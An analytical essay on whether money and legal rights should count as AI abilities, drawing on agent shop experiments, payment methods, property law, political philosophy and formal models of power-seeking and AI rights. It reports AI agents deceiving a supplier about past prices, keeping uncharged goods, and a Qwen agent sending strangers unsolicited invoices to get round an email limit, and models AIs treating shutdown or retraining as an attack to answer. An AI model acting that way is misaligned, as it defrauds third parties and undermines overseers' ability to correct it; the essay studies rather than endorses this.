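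The balances leave out the cost of running the models, which is $810 in fees per simulated year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. A shop owner choosing between the two models would want to subtract them, but a researcher comparing how well they bargain would not.

A model can also raise its balance by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. The benchmark includes money gained this way, so a high score could reflect better management or more willingness to cheat. Suleyman's later condition that the AI make its million legally would exclude some of these gains, but someone would then have to judge what was legal.

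A low score may also understate a model's skill. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026 and suspected throughout that it was taking a test. It recalled details of the paper that describes the benchmark, and it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. The score alone doesn't show whether its caution came from its suspicion, in which case it might do better in a real shop, or whether it is just a poor negotiator.

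### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes a trial in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

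Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. Staff talked it into giving discounts and free items, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

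Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer phase that ended that December. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including records of customers and of what each item cost. The business expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having money-losing weeks. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, the improvement doesn't show how much better the newer models were at running a shop.

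During this phase, Claudius still could not make payments itself, so it had to ask a human before buying anything. It had some skill at running a shop but little control over its spending. Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive, and Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. No human approved the discounts that Cash allowed, but Claudius did not decide on them alone. Spending without a human's approval is therefore different from spending on an agent's own authority.

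Anthropic then lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters were trying to get free things out of it, so the test was harder than running an ordinary shop, but it still revealed a weakness in the agent's control of money. If customers can easily talk an agent into spending its balance on them, they also have a good deal of control over it.

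Later experiments removed more human checks. In November 2026 Andon Labs set up 15 online businesses, five each for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each business received $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, as Faisal reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). All 15 lost money, according to the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

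| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The ranking put Astra first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have lost no money and ranked above all three. Fable was the only model that made steady sales, mostly of funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but it spent more on advertising than it earned. Three days is very little time for a new business to become profitable, so the result is weak evidence about what these models could do in a year. It does show that a bank balance can be a misleading measure of skill even when every agent starts with the same amount.

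Skill with money is an ordinary ability, however well these tests measure it. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, treated it as one in early 2026 when she gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of a useful cognitive task that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do.

### How agents pay

Control is harder to assess, because several people may be able to stop the same payment. An agent can pay by card, through a payment protocol or from a cryptocurrency wallet, and who can intervene depends on the method.

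With a **delegated card**, a user gives the agent the details of her own card or of a virtual card made for the purpose. She can set a spending limit, and she or the bank can block the card at any time. She can ask the bank to reverse a payment, but she may have trouble claiming she never authorised it. Under the American rules for debit cards, if she gives her card to another person, that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. The rules were written for people, so it is less clear how they apply to software.

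A **payment protocol** lets the user give more precise permission. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The user signs a digital "mandate" that records what the agent may buy. She approves the exact basket if she is present, but if she will be away, she can sign instructions in advance, such as to buy two concert tickets for less than $200 in total when they go on sale. The payments company Stripe introduced a similar safeguard that month, a token that lets an agent pay a particular seller up to a set amount without seeing the user's card number. The money usually still moves through a card or bank, which can refuse the payment.

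A **cryptocurrency wallet** depends on a private key, a long secret number. Whoever has the key can sign a payment, and the network carries out any properly signed payment without checking who or what signed it. No bank has to approve the payment, and normally nobody can reverse it once the network has confirmed it. An agent that holds the key can therefore pay without an account in anybody's name.

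Even then, people may be able to intervene. Whoever runs the agent's server can switch it off, and can often copy the key and empty the wallet. Companies that issue tokens tied to the dollar, such as Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens at a particular address. Many wallet services for agents keep the key on their own systems, so the agent has to ask the service to sign transactions, and the service can refuse or apply a spending limit.

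| Method | Who can stop a payment in advance | Who can undo it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated card | The cardholder, the bank or the card network | The bank, if a dispute succeeds |
| Protocol with spending limits | The user, the payment company or the bank | Depends on the card or account behind it |
| Wallet whose key the agent holds | Whoever runs the server, and the issuer of some tokens | Normally only the recipient, by sending the money back |

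### Whether a human could take the money back

The press has called the chatbot Truth Terminal an AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created it and gave it an account on the social network X in 2024. That summer, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after exchanging public messages with it. In October, someone unconnected with Ayrey created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT. The chatbot promoted it, admirers sent the chatbot tokens, and its holdings passed $1 million.

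Truth Terminal clearly influenced the tokens' value, but it did not control them. Ayrey controlled the wallet and vetted the chatbot's posts, so he could have moved the tokens against its stated wishes, and it could not have overridden him. He might have felt bound by those wishes, or by a promise to its followers, but that would have been his choice. It is also hard to say how much skill Truth Terminal needed to attract the money, since joke cryptocurrencies often rise and fall for no obvious reason.

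Another experiment gave AI agents more control over much less money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents, each given a computer, a checking account containing $300 and instructions to make as much money as possible. They ran for up to 72 hours and could spend the money without asking anyone. Together they spent about $360 of it and earned nothing from customers. Running the models cost Bottleneck Labs about another $2,800, which the agents could not have paid from their own accounts.

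One of the agents, which used Alibaba's model Qwen 3.8, started a service that checked computer code for problems. When its email provider limited its messages, the agent found that the payment company Stripe sends an email with every invoice. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. After complaints, Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices.

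The company could therefore stop the agents and keep the $1,740 left in their accounts, but it might not recover what they had already spent. The agents briefly controlled small sums, much as a Roman slave controlled a fund until his master took it back. The invoices gave the Qwen agent no further control, because it could not make the strangers pay them.

Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, has a larger budget. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna can decide what to buy, but Andon Labs can cancel the card. Andon Labs also signed the shop's three-year lease, at $7,500 a month or $270,000 in total, so it owes the rent even if Luna spends its whole budget badly.

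In all of these cases a human could have taken back at least the unspent money, but that may not always be easy. In *(How) Could an AI become an independent economic agent?*, Mati_Roy (2020) asked an online forum whether an AI could have money that no human owned. One reply described a company that has to let an AI manage its resources to stay competitive, although nobody there can understand the AI's decisions. The directors could legally take the resources back at any time, but doing so might ruin the company, so the AI would be independent in practice without owning anything.

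How much control an agent has over money depends on how much it can spend, how quickly somebody could stop it, and what they would lose by stopping it. An agent that manages millions but needs a signature may have more influence than an unsupervised agent with $300, if the person who signs always agrees.

### Who owns money that only software controls?

Suppose a woman puts $1,000 worth of cryptocurrency in a wallet, gives an AI agent the only key, and keeps no way to get the key back. The agent now has as much control over the coins as it could have, but it does not own them, because it is not a legal person. The coins probably still belong to her, just as a car still belongs to its owner after she gives a valet the only key. Being unable to retrieve the coins makes her ownership less useful but does not end it.

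Lawyers in England and Wales traditionally divided personal property into physical things and claims against other people. Cryptocurrency is not obviously either, which left some doubt about whether it could be property. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 says that something can be property even if it fits neither category, but it does not give software the right to own property.

The answer is less clear if the money came from somebody else. Agents can earn money, steal it or receive it as gifts:

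- If an agent earns fees for its operator's business, the fees normally belong to the operator.
- If it steals the money, the victim keeps a claim to it, although tracing coins through many wallets may be difficult.
- If a stranger sends it a gift, a court would have to decide what the sender intended. She may have meant to give the money to the person behind the agent, or to nobody the law recognises, in which case the gift may fail and she may be able to get the money back.

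An exchange in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) raises the same problem. One Claude agent offers another $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its human has let it buy one thing for less than $5 as a gift to itself. The human may sincerely have meant this, but the law does not recognise Claude as someone who can receive a gift. If the sale went through, the balls would most likely belong to the human who paid for them.

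An agent's instructions might change how it behaves, but they do not determine who legally owns the business. The prompt for the first phase of Project Vend, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, described Claudius as the owner of a vending machine. The prompt for Vending-Bench 2 describes the model as working for a company.

Replies on Mati_Roy's thread suggested several cases in which money might have no owner. One was the bitcoin of the currency's anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, which nobody appears to have touched for years. If Nakamoto is dead, the bitcoin belongs to his or her heirs or, failing that, probably to a government. In Britain, many unclaimed estates pass to the Crown under the rule of *bona vacantia* ("ownerless goods"). Another suggestion was the charitable foundation behind most IKEA shops, which has no owner. But the foundation is itself a legal person and can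 own things, as can a company without members if the law allows one to exist.

The most interesting suggestion was a bitcoin reward thought to be unclaimed, although someone had collected it in 2017, three years before the discussion. It was open to whoever first found two different inputs for which a standard formula called SHA-1 gives the same output. The arrangement still shows how software could gain control of money through skill alone, because the network would have paid the first correct solution whether or not a person had produced it. An agent that solved the problem could have sent the coins to its own wallet, and a court might then have had to decide between the person who ran the agent and the person who offered the reward.

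### Is money itself an ability?

Legal ownership depends on the law, while skill is part of the system. Money that an agent controls is harder to classify. It fails the copying test, so it is not a narrow ability. Philosophers writing about poor people have disagreed about whether money is a means or something closer to a permission, and the same question arises for an agent with no money.

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished freedom from the conditions for using it. He wrote that a man too poor to use his legal rights may get nothing out of them but still has the freedom they give him. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", he argued that if poverty were like a disease that kept a man from buying bread, as lameness keeps him from running, we would say he was unable to buy it, not unfree to. Berlin allowed that people see poverty as a lack of freedom when they believe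 other people's arrangements have caused it.

The American philosopher John Rawls drew a similar line in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he also treated money as a means. He said that poverty, ignorance and a general lack of means reduce the *worth* of liberty, which is how much a person can do with it, but do not limit liberty itself. A rich woman and a poor woman may have the same freedom to travel, but it is worth more to the rich one.

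The political philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected this in "Freedom and Money". He imagined a woman who wants to take a train to visit her sister in Bristol but cannot afford the fare. She is able to walk to the station and board the train, but if she does, the staff will remove her, and the law will support them. She is stopped by other people's interference, which is exactly what Berlin thought made a person unfree. If she has the fare, the staff let her stay.

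Cohen developed the point by imagining a society without money, in which the government owns everything and gives people tickets that list what they may do. A person whose ticket does not list a trip to Bristol is not free to make it. He argued that money works like a very flexible ticket. Ten dollars might allow someone to take a bus and buy a coffee, or to buy a sandwich and a newspaper, but not to do all four. He added that a person who lacks strength or intelligence may be unable to do something even if nobody would interfere, whereas a person who lacks money faces interference.

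Suppose an agent needs to rent a server for an hour, which costs $3, but its wallet is empty. The agent knows how to place the order, and its operator doesn't object. Berlin and Rawls would say that the agent is permitted to rent the server but lacks the means. Cohen would ask what happens if it tries to use the server anyway. The provider will refuse it access, and if it breaks in, its operator may face a lawsuit or prosecution. Paying $3 would remove the obstacle without changing the agent.

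Both descriptions are right about part of the case, because paying for the server and using it are different actions. The agent cannot send $3 that it doesn't have. The payment network will reject the attempt regardless of the law, so money is a means for the act of paying. But an agent with enough skill at hacking might be able to use the server without paying, and would then lack only permission. For the act of using the server, a payment works much as Cohen says.

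An important objection to Cohen is that having money is not enough to give someone permission. A train company can refuse a passenger who offers the full fare, and the server's owner can refuse to deal with AI agents at all. If a legislature banned AI systems from paying for anything, an AI system with enough money for a purchase still could not lawfully make it. Cohen could reply that money still removes one obstacle, just as a visa does for a traveller who also needs a ticket. But on that view, money is a condition of some permissions rather than a general licence.

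The two views differ further over stolen money. Suppose the agent breaks into somebody's wallet, takes $3 and pays for the server. It gets its hour because the provider sees an ordinary payment. But the agent had no permission to spend the money, so paying did not make its conduct lawful. Controlling money is enough to make it useful as a means, but the kind of permission that interested Cohen also requires owning the money or having the owner's consent.

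## Arguments for counting rights and money as abilities

There may be good reasons to include money and legal rights in a list of AI abilities, even though they are not narrow abilities, which depend only on the system that has them. One argument is based on consistency with entries that lists already contain, another on the value of prediction, and a third on a well-known list of human capabilities. None of these arguments depends on the claim that AI systems deserve rights or money.

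### Consistency with acting in the world

No system can act with nothing. A robot needs a body, and a software agent needs a computer, a network connection and websites that will serve it. Somebody could argue from this as follows:

1. Acting in the world belongs on a list of AI abilities.
2. A system can act only if it has tools, access and some cooperation from other people.
3. Some actions need money or legal rights in the same way. An agent cannot pay a supplier without funds, or sign a lease in its own name without the legal power to do so.
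4. A list should give the same treatment to things that play the same part in action.
5. So money and legal rights belong on the list too.

The third premise is plausible. An agent that has to get a crate across a city can steer a robot truck or pay a courier $40, so the truck and the $40 serve the same purpose. A legal right can likewise serve the same purpose as a tool, since a lease and a borrowed key will both get someone into a flat.

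The fourth premise seems to support the opposite conclusion, because lists of abilities include acting but not the tools for it. In a robotics test, the researchers supply the arm, the table and the cup, and they measure how often the system picks up the cup. If one system succeeds 90 times out of 100 and another succeeds 40 times with the same arm, the difference comes from the systems, and the arm isn't counted as an ability of either one. Treating money the same way would mean supplying it during the test and leaving it off the list.

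This objection works only if testers can supply money and rights the way they supply a robot arm. They can easily supply money. Andon Labs gave its agents imaginary dollars in one test and real dollars in another.

Legal rights are harder than money to provide in a test, because no laboratory can make an AI system a party to a binding contract. Testers can instead let the agent do all the bargaining for a contract that binds their own company. They can also simulate the law, using a mock court to hold agents to their promises in a simulated market, much as law students argue appeals in moot courts whose rulings bind nobody. A legislature could also grant the actual right for a limited time. For example, a statute could let an agent make contracts worth up to $1,000 during a trial period, just as many countries give learner drivers a provisional licence before an examiner tests how well they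 drive.

These substitutes would be imperfect. An agent might spend a tester's money more carelessly than money it could keep. This weakens the tests, although testers could reduce the problem by letting the agent carry its balance over between trials. A simulated court also cannot show how real banks and suppliers would treat an AI customer, but that is a gap in what we know about banks and suppliers, so it doesn't count against the test as a measure of the agent.

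A stronger defense of the consistency argument is that existing lists sometimes give credit for equipment. Two of the OECD's indicators rate robots, and a robot with nimble fingers can do better on them than one with the same software and a clumsy claw. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools. If a robot's gripper can raise its rating, a wallet built into an agent arguably should raise the agent's rating too.

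One answer is that a gripper is part of each robot, but a balance is not part of each agent. A factory that builds ten robots also builds ten grippers, while ten copies of an agent with one wallet must share its balance. Computing power is more like money in this respect. Yet when ARC Prize reported two scores for o3, it also reported how much computing power each required, treating that as a condition of the test and the score as the result.

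Legal rights also differ from tools because they can get an agent something from an unwilling person without any skill on the agent's part. Suppose a supplier is reluctant to deliver some coffee beans. A persuasive agent might win him over, and this could be included in a list of abilities as social skill. If the agent had an enforceable contract instead, a court could make the supplier pay damages, however badly the agent argued with him.

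The consistency argument does justify a more modest conclusion. A list of abilities that includes acting in the world can also include skill at paying and making contracts, since both are kinds of action. Testers would supply the money and either legal standing or a substitute for it.

### Predicting what a system can bring about

A forecaster may care less about consistency than about whether the list helps her see what is coming. Her argument has four steps:

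1. A list of AI abilities should tell us what AI systems will be able to bring about.
2. Money and legal rights change what a system can bring about, even if its skills stay the same.
3. A list that leaves out something with this effect will be worse at telling us.
4. So the list should include money and legal rights.

The first premise suits the purposes of an economist or a risk assessor, but not those of a developer comparing this year's model with last year's. For the economist and the risk assessor, the argument depends mainly on how much difference money and rights make.

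In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) propose a way to measure power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They give "money is power" as an example. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. A state's optimal value for a given goal is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from that state.

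POWER, which they write in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, is roughly the average optimal value over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over goals R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, V* is the optimal value of *s* for goal R, and R(s) is the reward for being in that state now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer choose where it starts. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for an agent that gives more weight to the distant future. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

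A small example shows how money can count as an ability. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on its end state, and each possible end state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the agent can reach only one end state, its average reward is 1/2. If it can reach two, it picks the better one and averages 2/3. With three, it averages 3/4.

The general formula for *n* end states is n/(n + 1). The chance that all *n* rewards fall below some number *x* is xⁿ, so the chance that the best one exceeds *x* is 1 − xⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

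Suppose an agent with no money can only stay on its present server, while $50 would also let it rent a faster machine or hire a person. The $50 opens two more end states and raises the agent's POWER from 1/2 to 3/4, although its skill has not changed. The same two options would raise the POWER of an agent that already had ten options only from about 0.91 to 0.92.

A right can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent can reach three end states, but there is a 50% chance that its operator will delete it first. Deletion is another end state with a random reward, so it is worth 1/2 on average. The agent's POWER is halfway between 1/2 and 3/4, or 5/8. A right against deletion would raise its POWER to 3/4 if the authorities reliably enforced the right, but would leave it at 5/8 if they ignored the right.

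### Whether POWER measures a skill

POWER belongs to a position, whoever occupies it. The definition assumes perfect play, so a beginner who takes over a winning chess position from a grandmaster has as much POWER as the grandmaster had. This is a serious objection to using POWER as a model for a list of abilities. In a similar example from Turner and colleagues, a reader of their paper could in principle pick the right lottery numbers, but nobody would normally describe her as able to win the lottery.

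They respond with a second version of POWER, which replaces perfect play with the best plan the agent knows. In their example, an agent can in principle reach five end states, but reaching either of two of them requires choosing one particular action from a set whose size is a number with about ten billion digits. With the same random rewards as before, an agent that acts blindly averages 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, it averages 3/4, and if it ever learned to reach all five, it would average 5/6. The environment doesn't change, so the whole increase comes from the agent's learning.

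A forecaster can therefore reply that the second version of POWER measures skill and position together, which is what she wants. The table gives the average reward for a random chooser and a perfect chooser, each with one or three end states.

| | One end state within reach | Three end states within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always chooses the best | 1/2 | 3/4 |

An agent can benefit from extra options only if it doesn't choose at random, and from good judgement only if it has more than one place to go. Neither an agent's skill nor its bank balance is enough on its own to predict whether it would reach 3/4. This is good support for the second and third premises.

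The table also shows the drawback of putting everything into one number. Three of the four agents score 1/2, so a developer cannot tell from the score whether an agent needs more training or more money. An economist might accept this, but she would still want to know which was missing before predicting the effect of a cheaper model or a new law.

POWER has other limits as a forecasting tool. It depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal gave a reward only for being switched off, an agent would have the most POWER when it was off. More POWER is also not always worth pursuing. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3. The first move is best with a probability of only 1/3, because the agent can usually get what it wants more quickly by the other route. Similarly, an agent that could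 use a free server would waste time by first earning money to rent one.

The paper's main theorems concern perfect agents in finite environments that the agents can fully observe. Real agents make mistakes and have incomplete information, and the paper doesn't model prices, courts or banks. The $50 calculation shows that money *can* increase what an agent is able to achieve without any change in its skill, but it doesn't estimate how much $50 would do for any real system.

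### A game in which rights change the outcome

A second formal model, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, deals with rights directly. It is a game between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level abilities and goals that partly conflict with those of humans. For simplicity, all humans count as one player and all AI systems as another.

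Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so it includes a company shutting down or retraining its AI system. The following payoffs apply under present law, where the AI systems are property and have no rights.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
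| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides would do better in peace, at 3,000 each, than in war, at 1,000 each. But if humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by leaving humans alone. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma. War is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The exact numbers are arbitrary, since the result depends on their order.

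Salib and Goldstein then add trade, supposing that a human and an AI agree to exchange goods for payment. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. Without an enforceable contract, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so neither side has a reason to keep the agreement. With a contract, if only one side breaks the agreement, a court makes it compensate the other, and both end up with 2. Each side then does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does.

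A successful attack gains 5,000 but can happen only once, while trade gains each side 3 per exchange and can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. From then on, neither side can expect to gain by attacking a partner who would have gone on trading. This holds only if neither side knows in advance which exchange will be the last, since a side that knew could plan to attack just before it.

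The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise anyone could take what it earned. Salib and Goldstein add the right to sue anyone who damages it, because an offer from someone who could legally destroy the AI is closer to a threat.

A right not to be deleted works much less well by itself. In the model, it can produce a peace in which the AIs obey and get 1,500 while humans exploit them and get 3,500. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this peace is impossible. The AIs need at least 1,000 to match what they would get by fighting back, which leaves humans at most 2,999, and humans can get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. A forecaster using this model would therefore need to know which rights an AI system had, because an entry with only the words "has enforceable rights" would not distinguish the rights that lead to stable trade from the right that may change nothing.

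Even with contract and property rights, war remains a second equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The more future trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. Suppose the AIs must decide once between attacking now and trading permanently. If trade is worth 5,001 to them, they should choose it only if they think the chance of a human attack is below about 0.1%. If it is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%.

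The game supports the claim that rights matter for prediction, since granting them can change the likely outcome from war to trade without changing anybody's skill. But the AIs are just as able to attack after the grant. Both they and the humans have less reason to attack, so part of the effect comes from incentives, which fit poorly on a list of abilities. If everything that improved a forecast belonged on the list, it would also have to include the system's goals and the price of electricity.

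The forecaster can avoid this by keeping to the words "able to bring about". Contract rights still count under that wording because they let an AI make exchanges that nobody would otherwise trust it to complete, but their effect in discouraging attacks does not count.

Salib and Goldstein argue that lawmakers should grant these rights to make people safer, not that rights are abilities. They write that "rights are empowering" and take seriously the worry that AI systems would use their wealth to become dangerous. But they distinguish between two ways this could happen. An AI could buy data and computing power to increase its intelligence and other "intrinsic capabilities", or it could buy weapons and influence, as humans do.

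If an agent spends $1 million on making itself a better engineer, the money is gone and a list of its skills will include the improvement, so the list doesn't need a separate entry for money. If the agent keeps the $1 million or buys influence with it, the list of skills will not change. The prediction argument is strongest for resources like these, which the agent has not turned into skills.

The effect of a right also depends on its holder's skills. Salib and Goldstein think that rights would make little difference to weak AI systems, which humans can control anyway, or to systems so powerful that they could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. They expect rights to matter for the wide range of systems in between. A forecaster who recorded a system's rights would therefore have to consider them together with its skills.

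### The precedent of human capabilities

The third argument is based on a list of what *people* can do. The list comes from the capability approach, which Amartya Sen developed from 1979 onwards to assess what people are able to do and be, not only what they have.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen gave this idea a mathematical form. A person can obtain certain goods and use them in certain ways. Each pairing of goods with a way of using them produces a life she could lead, and her capability is the set of all such lives. Her capability grows if she gets a bicycle and already knows how to ride, or if she learns to ride a bicycle she already has. Like the second version of POWER, this measure rises with both resources and skill.

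The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further than Sen and wrote down a list. Her ten "central capabilities" include life, bodily health, practical reason and play. The tenth is control over one's environment, and its material half includes being able to hold property, both land and movable goods, on an equal basis with others. In a version from 2000, she added that this had to be a real opportunity and not merely a formal one. The argument from precedent uses her list as follows:

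1. Nussbaum's list is a serious account of what people are able to do and be.
2. It includes being able to hold property.
3. Lists of AI abilities already borrow many of their headings from accounts of human abilities.
4. So a list of AI abilities may include being able to hold property.

Her list is a better precedent for counting legal rights than for counting money. Several of its items depend on law, such as freedom from unwarranted searches and the right to seek work on equal terms. Money is not a separate item, and she doesn't mention controlling money without legally owning it, which is the form of wealth AI agents are most likely to have now.

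Nussbaum also separates two kinds of capability, and the argument depends on which kind she put on her list. **Internal capabilities** are a person's developed traits and skills, such as reading or thinking critically about politics. **Combined capabilities** are internal capabilities plus social, political and economic conditions in which the person can actually choose to use them. She points out that many societies teach people to think and speak about politics and then punish them for doing it. Those people have the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one.

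Nussbaum's central capabilities are combined capabilities. Her internal capabilities roughly correspond to narrow abilities, and her combined capabilities to wide ones. But a dissident with a hidden printing press has the wide ability to publish a leaflet, since she has the skill, the paper and the press, and still lacks the combined capability, because she can publish only by risking prison. So a combined capability usually requires permission as well as means.

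So the precedent applies to a list of combined capabilities. The cognitive lists by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues are much closer to lists of internal capabilities, which would not include being able to hold property, even for humans.

A deeper objection is that Nussbaum's list states what societies owe people. She chose the ten capabilities because she thinks a life with human dignity requires them, and she holds that a just government must secure each one for every citizen, at least up to some threshold. People also have a capacity for cruelty, but it isn't on the list because nobody is entitled to exercise it. An AI risk assessor needs the opposite rule, because skill at hacking or deception should be among the first abilities listed, whether or not anybody values it.

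In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum adapted the ten headings to other species and suggested that the counterpart of property rights is respect for the places where animals live. Elephants cannot register a claim to a forest or manage it as an investment, but the heading still applies to them because of what she thinks humans owe them. Someone who copied the heading onto a list of AI abilities for the same reason would be making a claim about what AI systems are owed, which the other entries on the list do not involve.

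A defender of the precedent can answer that the capability approach predates Nussbaum's list and doesn't depend on it. Sen declined to endorse any fixed list and often used capabilities to compare how people were actually living. The best-known measure to come out of this work is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It describes countries rather than setting out what anyone is owed, and it includes money, in the form of national income per person, alongside life expectancy and schooling.

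Given this reply, part of the argument still holds. People who accept the capability approach do count resources when they describe a person's position in the world, and an economist could reasonably do the same for AI systems. But the index includes income as a stand-in for a decent standard of living, and nobody reads it as a measure of talent. If a country discovers oil, its score may rise the next year even though its engineers and teachers are no more skilled.

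## Arguments against counting rights and money as abilities

One argument against counting rights and money as abilities is that an AI system can gain either without getting better at any task.

### The measurement argument

1. A score for a system's abilities should change only when the system changes.
2. A new law, a court ruling or a deposit can change a system's rights or money while the system stays the same.
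3. A score that counts rights and money can therefore change when the system has not.
4. So a score for abilities should not count them.

Australian courts ruled in 2021 that DABUS, Stephen Thaler's inventing machine, could be an inventor, and in 2022 that it could not. If a list of AI abilities had included "can be an inventor", the entry would have been true of DABUS in Australia after the first ruling and false after the second, although nobody claimed that the machine had become worse at designing containers. In Britain the entry would have been false the whole time.

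An invented example shows how much counting rights and money could affect a score. Suppose a testing organisation gives up to 20 points for each of five entries. It bases the points for reasoning, using software and earning money in a simulated shop on test results. A system gets all 20 points for rights if the law lets it own property and make contracts, and none otherwise. It also gets one point for every $500 it controls, up to $10,000. The table gives made-up scores for one agent in three situations.

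| Invented entry | In a country with AI rights | In a country without them | In the first country, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Using software | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Earning money in a test | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Enforceable rights | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Money under its control | 8 ($4,000) | 8 ($4,000) | 12 ($6,000) |
| Total | 68 | 48 | 76 |

The agent loses 20 points by crossing a border, and would lose the same 20 if a court in the first country struck down the law. A rival in the second country, with the same $4,000 but no rights, could score 18, 18 and 16 on the three skills, 12 points more than this agent. Its total would be only 60, so it would still rank below the agent.

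Counting money as an ability can also count one improvement twice or reward an agent that hasn't improved. Suppose training makes an agent better at earning, which raises its score for that skill by 4 points. The agent then earns an extra $2,000, which adds another 4 points, while an equal improvement in reasoning would count only once. If a stranger had given the agent the $2,000 instead, its total would have risen by 4 points without any improvement in its skills.

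A bank balance is left over from earlier work, so adding it to a model's score would favour models that had been working longest. Similarly, a runner's medals are evidence of her speed, but adding them to her race times would favour whoever had been racing longest. Some entries on published lists also overlap, but testers give the model new questions for each one. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, score mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning separately, although a model that improves at one will often improve at the other. A balance might still reveal something that a short test misses, such as the discipline to stay solvent for years, but testers who care about that can run the simulated shop for longer.

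However, existing scores already break the rule in the first step. Extra computing raised o3's score on visual puzzles, and rewording a question can change a model's answer, though neither alters the model. If testers accept these shifts, objecting to one caused by a legal right may seem arbitrary.

The rule does need amending so that a score changes only when the system changes or the testers change the stated conditions of the test. Even so, tools and rights would affect scores differently. A calculator raises a model's score only if the model uses it to get more answers right. The rights in the invented list add 20 points even if the agent never signs a contract and wouldn't know how to. To treat a right like a calculator, testers would have to supply it and give points only for what the agent did with it.

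A philosopher might object that the rule assumes what it is supposed to prove. If some abilities depend on a thing's surroundings, as a key's power to open a particular door does, then a score for abilities should sometimes change when only the surroundings have changed. This would be a good objection if the rule were a claim about what abilities are, but the rule is more plausible as a claim about what a score is for. A developer comparing this year's model with last year's needs the rule even if she agrees that some abilities depend on surroundings.

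If a country lets AI systems make contracts, a forecaster may want their ability scores to jump, because the new law could affect next year's markets. The measurement argument gives her no reason to ignore the law. But a scale that adds 20 points for the power to make contracts would serve her badly too, because the scale's designer chose that number without estimating what the agent could do with a contract. The scale would give the same 20 points to an agent that bargains well, which might find the power very useful, and to a chess program, which might have no use for it.

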